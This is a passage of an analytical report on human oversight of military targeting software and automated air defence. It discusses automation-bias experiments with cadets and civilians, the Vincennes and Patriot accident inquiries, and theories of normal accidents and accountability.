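States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the Geneva process, as they did with anti-personnel landmines. The United Nations General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can block it. Its resolution 79/62 of December 2024, which called for further consultations on these weapons, passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. But its resolutions cannot impose binding limits on weapons, and a treaty negotiated without the main military powers would bind only the states that joined it. The Geneva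 process includes those powers, but any of its 128 members can still veto an agreement when the two years are over.

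## Experiments and surveys on people working with targeting advice

Most of the rules described so far rely on a person to review what a machine proposes. That person adds a real check only if they reject wrong proposals more often than right ones, or notice dangers the machine has missed. This is hard to measure in a war, because nobody may ever learn which proposals were wrong. In an experiment, researchers decide which advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it.

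### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, for example when software marks a water tanker as a rocket launcher and an officer approves the strike. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer may not check for civilians, for example, if the software shows no warning about them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) explain in *What is Human in Judgment* that people who make these errors treat the machine's output as a substitute for finding and weighing the information themselves.

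Checking advice takes time and attention, so people tend to do less of it when they are rushed or have other work. They also defer more when they doubt their own ability. Accurate software can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made more of these errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen two hundred correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

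The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject sound advice because it comes from a machine. A person can show neither, so a low rate of automation bias does not imply a high rate of aversion.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

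Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile, using the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. They described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

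The analysis of automation bias covers only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. When the AI gave wrong advice, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1% and 15.0 to 21.3%, do not overlap. The estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and beliefs about it.

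This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to rely on trained reviewers, but it doesn't show that the training caused the difference. The researchers could not randomly assign people to four years at a military academy. The cadets were all at an American institution, were mostly men, and took part three years after the public did. They also got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, which is about what guessing would produce. The statistical adjustment accounts for some differences between the groups but not others, such as how hard people tried.

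The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers had described the adviser as extensively tested, and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the label were reliable. In the experiment, however, the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. An army that overstates how well it has tested its software could therefore mislead its more careful officers as well.

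Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 45% of cases in both groups, meaning that the advice was right and the participant did not switch. This figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. It covers 1,592 rounds, but there should have been only about 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total if 702 people each played five easier rounds and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

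The same problem probably affects the results for wrong advice. A participant who made a mistake alone and then received advice that repeated it would count as not having switched. The 8.3% therefore does not mean that the cadets identified the aircraft correctly in the other 91.7% of cases. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

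### Knowing a little about AI

The public sample came from an earlier, larger experiment with the same task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a preprint of an article published the following year, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They measured reliance by how often people changed their answer after advice, whether or not the advice was right, and only some of that reliance was a mistake.

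The researchers expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most. People who know nothing about it may be wary, while those who know a lot are aware of its limits. The results fit this pattern. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most.

Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, so it is unclear whether individuals go through these stages as they learn. If they do, a short introductory course could make a wary officer too trusting. The effects were modest. Harder pictures raised switching by about 3.5 percentage points. People who had got every practice picture wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. The main statistical model explained only about 2% of the variation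 in switching.

### A replica of a real targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) comes much closer to actual targeting work. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* appears to describe the same project, and compares AI-assisted targeting with targeting based on traditional intelligence.

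The result is evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever the software proposes. But it doesn't show that they can find the software's errors, since an officer who distrusts every AI proposal will refuse some right ones as well as some wrong ones. To test whether officers can tell the difference, researchers would need to plant known errors and see whether officers refuse those more often than the other proposals. People who are cautious in a study may also become less so after weeks of routine approvals, particularly if their commander wants more targets.

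### Advice on a moral choice

Some targeting judgements have no correct answer to measure mistakes against. When a commander decides whether expected civilian harm is excessive, an adviser can change how the commander weighs the lives at stake without adding any facts.

Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The adviser, a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21, helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets. Each cadet then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about six million deaths) to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers (about four million).

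After receiving written advice to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same for the robot adviser (49%) and the human adviser (48%). The adviser then recommended the opposite, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their choice again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice.

No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. The dilemma is also far cruder than a real judgement about proportionality. Still, the cadets readily changed their answers in both directions, which suggests that whichever advice comes last could have a lot of influence.

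### Simulated decisions to kill

The most alarming figures come from experiments with civilian participants. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulation of drone warfare with 135 undergraduates in a laboratory and repeated it with 423 volunteers online. They told participants that mistakes would kill innocent people, and showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

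In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each. A symbol on each image marked the place as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol they remembered and rated their confidence. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed in a random half of the trials, regardless of whether the participant was right.

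| | Students in the laboratory (135) | Online volunteers (423) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The online volunteers' final answers in these trials were right less than half the time. On their own, they had been right about two-thirds of the time, so when the robot disagreed with them, it was usually wrong. When it agreed, participants in both experiments almost always kept their answer and felt about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though the agreement gave them no information about whether they were right.

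Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, though the participants had some reason to defer to the robot. Nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right, so they never saw it fail, and their average confidence in their own first answers was only about 55 out of 100. On the other hand, the robot had told them that it could make mistakes, and its frequent disagreement might have made them suspicious. Targeting staff can also lack feedback when reliable news about a strike arrives late or not at all.

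Participants were less willing to reverse their answer when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. They were also more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. So they kept some judgement of their own, but their accuracy still fell sharply.

A physically present robot influenced the students no more than a projected one. Online, people reversed their answer in 65.1% of cases when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, and in 68.9% when the same machine talked and responded to their choices. The difference is small, but it could matter for newer tools that discuss their proposals in ordinary sentences. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) notes that little research has compared how conversational interfaces and dashboards affect what people understand and how much they rely on the system.

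These results differ from those from West Point, where even the public rarely followed wrong advice. Part of the gap comes from the counting, since Holbrook and colleagues looked only at trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. The participants also had very different evidence. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the picture with a guide, while in the drone simulation they had only a faint memory of a symbol shown for less than a second. If this explains the difference, a targeting officer with access to the original images may be a much better check than one who sees only a dot on a map and a score.

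### A thousand proposed targets

Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the 100 errors, they approve 70 wrong targets. These numbers are hypothetical, but the same formula works for any others:

wrong targets approved = proposals × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The table shows how the result changes with the catch rate. The last column assumes that reviewers do not reject any correct targets.

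| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10.0% |
| 30% | 70 | 7.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |

Every row has a "human in the loop" because a person approves every target, but in the first row that person does not affect who is attacked.

A reviewer whose aversion to the advice leads them to refuse three proposals in ten at random also stops about 30 of the 100 errors, but refuses 270 correct targets as well. Of the 700 approved targets, 70 are wrong, which is 10%, the same rate as with no review. There are fewer wrong strikes only because there are fewer strikes, though this still benefits the people who would have been hit by mistake. A commander who is losing 270 valid targets may press the reviewer to refuse less.

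The number of proposals also matters. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes how targeting software affects people's responses to a recommendation from how it affects the scale and speed of attacks. If faster software tripled the number of proposals to 3,000 with the same error rate, reviewers would have to catch about 77% of the errors, instead of 30%, to keep the number of wrong targets at 70. Without more staff or hours, they would also have a third of the time for each proposal.

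A second reviewer may help less than expected. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of errors, 70 of 100 wrong targets get past one reviewer and 49 get past two. But if both look at the same screen and miss the same errors, the number stays close to 70.

Better software could do more to reduce wrong strikes than either reviewer. With an error rate of 5%, only 50 of the 1,000 proposals would be wrong, so even without review there would be fewer wrong strikes than in the original example. This is the best argument against judging a system only by how carefully people review its proposals. But it depends on knowing the error rate where the army is fighting, and more accurate software may also make reviewers less careful.

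The example leaves out errors of omission, such as when neither the software nor the reviewer notices a clinic beside a valid target. The experiments also do not show what share of errors real targeting staff would catch, especially if they had only a few seconds per target, as disputed reports from Gaza have described. An army could estimate the share for its own staff by placing known errors among the proposals in an exercise.

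### Training, explanations and first judgements

Many governments have accepted that training can help. The American-led declaration on military AI calls for it, and an earlier version of the Geneva text, from May 2025, called for measures to detect, correct or mitigate automation bias. The evidence that training helps is mainly indirect. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit, and in the nine-country experiment people with the most background in AI relied on it least. Neither study compared people who had taken a particular course with similar people who had not.

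Training does not remove the need for good design. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends qualification standards for users and says developers must explain clearly what their systems can and cannot do.

One design option is to show people the information without a recommendation. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested this in the early 2000s for a new version of the US Navy's Tomahawk missile that operators could redirect in flight. Up to 128 missiles might be in the air for one strike. If a new target appeared, someone would have to choose quickly which missile to send.

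Working on paper, 64 engineering students each chose a missile from a table, once without help and once with icons showing an algorithm's top three options in order. For half of the students, the instructions included intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account, which made its first choice wrong. The ranking made people significantly faster, but not significantly more accurate overall. They made significantly more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024).

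Cummings and Guerlain therefore split the task between the computer and the operator. In the next prototype, the computer would do the tedious, rule-based work of finding all the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead. It would list them unranked, and the operator would choose. They presented this as a cautious starting point, since nobody had yet used the new missile, and planned to reconsider recommendations later. They also cited a study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots with an aid did better than those without one when the aid's advice was right, and worse when the advice was wrong.

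This division of work suits missiles better than it suits a search for unknown targets. An officer would have little use for a list of every vehicle in a region that didn't show which might be rocket launchers, but software that marks some of them as possible launchers has already made a recommendation.

Explanations are another option. Schneier notes that explanatory features in the Israeli experiments reduced aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. But lower aversion means that people accept more proposals, which is an improvement only if the additional ones are mostly correct. Kahn and colleagues warn that overly simple or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A useful test would measure separately how explanations affect people's acceptance of correct and incorrect proposals.

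Designers can also make people stop and think, for example by requiring them to make a judgement before they see the advice, or by showing advice only on request. Psychologists call these measures cognitive forcing functions. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust in AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* also finds that studies of these measures have mostly used low-risk settings.

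Making a judgement before seeing a machine's advice does not reliably stop people from deferring to it. Every participant in the drone simulation committed to an answer before the robot gave its own, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. The cadets also answered first and seldom switched to follow wrong advice, but they had better evidence to go on. An early judgement also leaves a record of any disagreement, so a commander could send those cases to another analyst.

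### What officers say about trust

What people say in surveys about which systems they would trust may differ from what they do with a particular proposal. The political scientist Paul Lushenko has surveyed American officers several times. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), he asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge invented systems whose features vary, to show which features change their answers.

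The Modern War Institute published an account of a survey on battlefield AI that varied nine features, including how the military uses a system, for what outcomes and with what oversight. Lushenko (2024) found in *Trust but verify* that service members doubted the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a major power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and whether regulators oversaw it.

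Officers can also approve of using AI-enhanced weapons they do not trust, according to *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023). Approval is therefore poor evidence that an officer considers a system reliable. Officers might approve of using a system they distrust because the enemy has similar weapons or because superiors expect it.

Younger people in uniform seem similarly cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), Lushenko and the ICRAC co-founder Robert Sparrow question the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. Kahn and colleagues describe the cadets in that study as trusting AI in theory but holding conservative views about its proper use and oversight. The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues surveyed were more likely than the public to see benefits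 in AI, but also more likely to worry about its dangers. Slightly more of these cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while clearly more of the public agreed than disagreed.

In the aircraft task, these attitudes towards AI had no significant effect on whether people followed its wrong advice, once the researchers had adjusted for other differences. A ministry that wants to know whether its officers will catch errors should therefore test them with wrong advice, because a questionnaire about trust may not predict what they will do.

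### Students, volunteers and trained crews

In a study by Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. This casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument, made in 2023, that the public could stand in for military staff because there was no reason for the two groups to differ on a simple identification task. Trained officers could therefore follow wrong advice far less often than estimates based on students or online volunteers suggest.

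Experiments with civilians are still useful for showing how the bias works. The effect appears among students, paid volunteers and pilots, so it is probably not limited to people who know nothing about the work. The Patriot missile crews of 2003, discussed in the next section, had military training. But how often people make errors depends heavily on the task. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task "bears no resemblance" to real military procedures for detecting threats, and they call for tests with military and police personnel.

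Cadets are an imperfect substitute too. Most have never worked through a night of targeting or used one system for months. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces. They also point out that standing orders could require staff to trust software more than they should. An officer who obeyed such orders could follow wrong advice without being biased.

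Real crews have advantages that most of these participants lacked, such as colleagues, legal advisers and several sources of intelligence. They also face fatigue, danger and pressure to act quickly, which might make them less careful than someone taking a 12-minute survey. Their catch rate could therefore be higher or lower than these experiments suggest.

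## Accident investigations of automated weapons

Accident inquiries examine trained crews using live weapons in battle, conditions that no experiment can reproduce. Recordings sometimes show, second by second, what was on the crew's screens. Two of the best-documented cases went wrong in opposite ways. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's radar was tracking correctly. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft after their computers reported missiles that did not exist.

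### Iran Air 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, displays and missile control. Aegis could track an aircraft but not identify its type. The captain had to turn a key to fire. On the morning of 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday.

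*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) describes an earlier attack as background. In May 1987 the captain of another American warship, USS Stark, decided not to fire on an approaching Iraqi jet, which then launched two missiles and killed 37 of the crew. The United States responded by giving captains more freedom to fire first.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The table gives the main steps in local time, with distances in nautical miles.

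| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:47 | An aircraft over Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away at 900 feet, with a transponder code of the kind airliners use | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for aircraft coming from Iran |
| 10:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | An operator saw a military code on a separate indicator and announced a possible F-14 |
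| 10:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain planned to fire at 20 miles; an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this |
| 10:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain held fire while the crew repeated its warnings by radio, without an answer |
| 10:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet, still climbing | A petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
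| 10:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The captain turned the key five seconds into the minute |

Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet and inside its assigned air corridor. All 290 people on board died.

The F-14 report came from an indicator that did not follow aircraft automatically. Its operator had set it to the distance of Bandar Abbas and had to move it by hand as the airliner flew on. If the indicator was not moved, it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator also checked the airline schedule, but the flight had left 27 minutes late.

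The petty officer's report of a descent is harder to explain, because the petty officer's own console showed the altitude rising. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure a fighter is attacking may misread contrary evidence. The officer advising the captain on air threats also had the altitude figures on a console, but relied on trusted colleagues and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything". The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

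Aegis may have contributed to the mistake even if its data were correct. Bode and Watts point out that the system automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, to match the number used by another ship, without the captain realising. The number 4474 then went to an American aircraft far to the south-east. According to the Pentagon's timeline, an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:52, when that aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, much faster than it ever did. They may have been remembering the American aircraft's speed, though the tapes cannot prove this.

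Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered and had come from a military airfield. If Crowe was right, the crew could have read every number correctly and still fired. The loss of control would then have begun earlier, with the order to treat aircraft from Iran as enemies until proven otherwise. Crist ordered that guidance corrected.

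The captain had little time to get such proof. He learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired, and Crist put the time for the final decision at less than a minute. During those four minutes, one of the ship's two guns failed, and the ship made a hard turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles to the east, tracked the same aircraft without Aegis, and its captain judged it no threat. Two of the frigate's crew had identified it as a flight carrying pilgrims. The airliner was not heading for the Sides, so the frigate's captain could safely wait, and the comparison does not show that an older system was safer.

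### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The crew had followed the rules of engagement, but their missile killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

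Several faults had produced that symbol and left it unchallenged. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to match a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because of a power fault that gave no warning in the cockpit. A second type of identification code might still have worked, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace.

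The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, perhaps because he counted from a later point. The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so by either estimate, waiting might have saved the airmen. But the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

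After this shooting, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left Patriot in automatic mode (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The interceptor was searching for a ballistic missile but hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft.

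Training crews to trust their instruments more would have helped on the Vincennes in 1988, because a glance at the right readout would have contradicted the shouted reports. The same training could have made the Patriot accidents of 2003 more likely, because those crews already trusted their instruments too much. If they had looked harder at the screen, they would have seen the same false symbol, so they needed information from another source, such as flight plans or a working radio link.

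The F/A-18 case also shows that a human action before a launch may be weak evidence of meaningful human control. The tactical director's order started the attack, so a person was formally in the loop, but he did not know he was giving an order to fire.

### Hawley on training and vigilance

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and written an unpublished paper in 1992 on the risks of automating air defence. After the shootings, a general asked him how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

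Hawley thinks it is close to impossible for a crew to monitor an automated weapon and step in when it fails. People are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works, and if they seldom do the job themselves, they lose the skill and awareness they need to intervene. More automation can therefore require more expertise from the crew, even though they have less to do moment to moment.

He traces the problem partly to Patriot's design. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost any object in its path would be hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Its automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement. When the army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use this mode.

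That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley says the army came home overconfident, then cut crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews. The army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that crews had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic "have atrophied". According to Hawley's earlier report, the army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and found Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

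The result was the kind of automation bias seen in the experiments, but Hawley puts little blame on the operators, who did what the army had taught them. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. American air defence units have long had to keep weapons under "positive human control", but nobody has clearly defined the term, and Hawley complains that commanders treat "a warm body" at the controls as enough.

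Hawley based his findings on interviews, documents and observation of training. He had predicted trouble 11 years earlier, so he may have been inclined to see his warnings confirmed. But the British board and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, also criticised how much crews relied on the software. The panel and Hawley both recommended giving operators more involvement and control, but Hawley says in *Patriot Wars* that it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If he is right, adding an approval button will achieve little unless the army also keeps crews in the job long enough to become experts.

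### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow had a more pessimistic explanation for disasters like these. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have two properties:

- **Interactive complexity.** Parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see or quickly understand.
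- **Tight coupling.** One step follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people cannot stop a failure from spreading.

Complexity and tight coupling are each manageable alone. In a complex but loosely connected organization such as a university, a mistake in one department seldom makes the others fail. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly predictable ways. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare.

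The Tornado shooting fits this description well. A failed transponder, broad criteria, missing codes and a delayed radio set might each have been harmless alone, and the crew had no time to discover how they had combined. The F/A-18 case illustrates Perrow's further point that safety devices can add new interactions. Commanders put the launchers on standby to prevent a mistaken launch, but as a result an ordinary order to get ready took on a second meaning that the person who gave it did not foresee. Hawley describes the Patriot shootings as normal accidents.

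Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied how some organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, run dangerous, complex operations with remarkably few accidents. On American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck, they found constant training, several people checking the same task, and leaders who put safety first. Authority also moved to whoever saw the problem, so even a junior sailor could halt flight operations.

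By this standard the Patriot units of 2003 were badly run, and better organisation might have prevented both shootings. Hawley writes that army Patriot units still did not qualify as high-reliability organisations in 2017. He cites Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who found that people in such organisations stay alert to small signs of failure. Crews who practise a fixed drill and then rotate to other jobs have little chance to develop that habit.

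The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two approaches against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He chose a case that seemed to favour the optimists, since there had been no accidental nuclear war, but he found a long series of close calls in the archives.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence. He also set off a sabotage alarm at bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to jets armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

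In another of Sagan's cases, a safeguard created the danger. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons regularly circled near the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if communications with the base failed, a crew could report whether it still existed. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, officers in the United States could have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack, which the flights were meant to help them recognise.

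Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained this history better. He also found that military organisations had often hidden or explained away their failures, which made it harder to learn from them. But people stopped the jets at Volk Field, which a proponent of high reliability theory can count as a success. La Porte objected that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent every accident, and that the two approaches were less opposed than Sagan suggested. A close call is weak evidence for choosing between the theories, because normal accident theory explains why it happened and high reliability theory explains why it went no further.

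For air defence, the two explanations lead to different remedies. If the main problem is organisation, armies should train crews better and listen to those who report faults. If it is structure, they also need to loosen the system, for example by making it wait for outside confirmation or by switching off automatic fire when few missiles are expected. The Patriot inquiries give reasons for both. These cases cannot settle whether complexity makes full human control impossible in general.

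### Who takes the blame

When many faults combine to cause an accident, the public and the organisation may still look for one person who made the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person's position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of the same name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

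Elish drew the idea mainly from two accidents. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed, because the light reflected only the electrical signal sent to the valve. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and they received much of the blame. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that height. They stalled the aircraft, and 228 people died. Elish argued that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors more than on how automation had shaped their skills and confused them.

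The F/A-18 shooting resembles these cases. The army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unwarranted and an example of hindsight bias, since the board knew by then that the missile track was false.

The Vincennes inquiry fits Elish's argument less well, because the Pentagon protected its people as well as the Aegis system. Crowe wrote, as Elish would expect, that Aegis had performed as designed and that people had made mistakes. But he found no culpable conduct aboard and placed the principal responsibility on Iran. The Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, though it faulted one officer for not properly verifying what he told the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The defense secretary directed that an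 administrative censure of one individual be withdrawn, in a memorandum included in another copy of the inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

The British board did not single out the Patriot crew either. It listed eight contributory factors, including the software's criteria and the route the Tornado had to fly. Investigators can resist the tendency Elish described, and two accidents chosen to illustrate it are not enough to establish how common it is. Sometimes the operator is at fault. The idea is most useful as a warning about rules that make one person responsible for each attack. If that person cannot understand or stop what the weapon does, such rules will secure accountability only in name.

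### Twenty-eight air defence systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least sixty states have operated, from guns that protect a ship at close range to interceptors for ballistic missiles. They described what each system does automatically and how upgrades had changed this. Where they could, they also recorded its reaction time and how many targets it can follow at once. They then examined four systems involved in disasters: Aegis and Patriot, the Buk that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, and the Tor that shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020.

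Bode and Watts argue that human control has become "meaningless" in some situations, partly because operators cannot deliberate at the speed of the machine. Five of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode. Control has also shrunk gradually, as each upgrade automated a little more of the work. Bode and Watts claim that decades of this practice have created an unspoken norm that a minimal human role counts as control. This norm could undermine any treaty that requires meaningful human control, because governments would interpret the requirement according to existing practice.

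The catalogue is good evidence that automation is widespread and fast, but it relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts call their entries indicative. They also chose some systems for their role in well-known disasters. Most importantly, the public rarely knows the rules of engagement, so a six-second reaction time is evidence of what a system can do, not of how often crews let it do so.

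The claim about a norm is harder to test, since Bode and Watts say that policymakers do not state the norm openly. Their best evidence is that even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote in 2020 that Iron Dome and Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre's method could lower the standard this way, because it starts from existing weapons. But the campaign gave reasons unrelated to habit, namely that these systems fire mainly at munitions, in fairly controlled surroundings, and that a person can override them. People may accept these systems because they pose less danger to civilians, in which case people would have no reason to accept the same six seconds for a weapon that attacks vehicles in a town.

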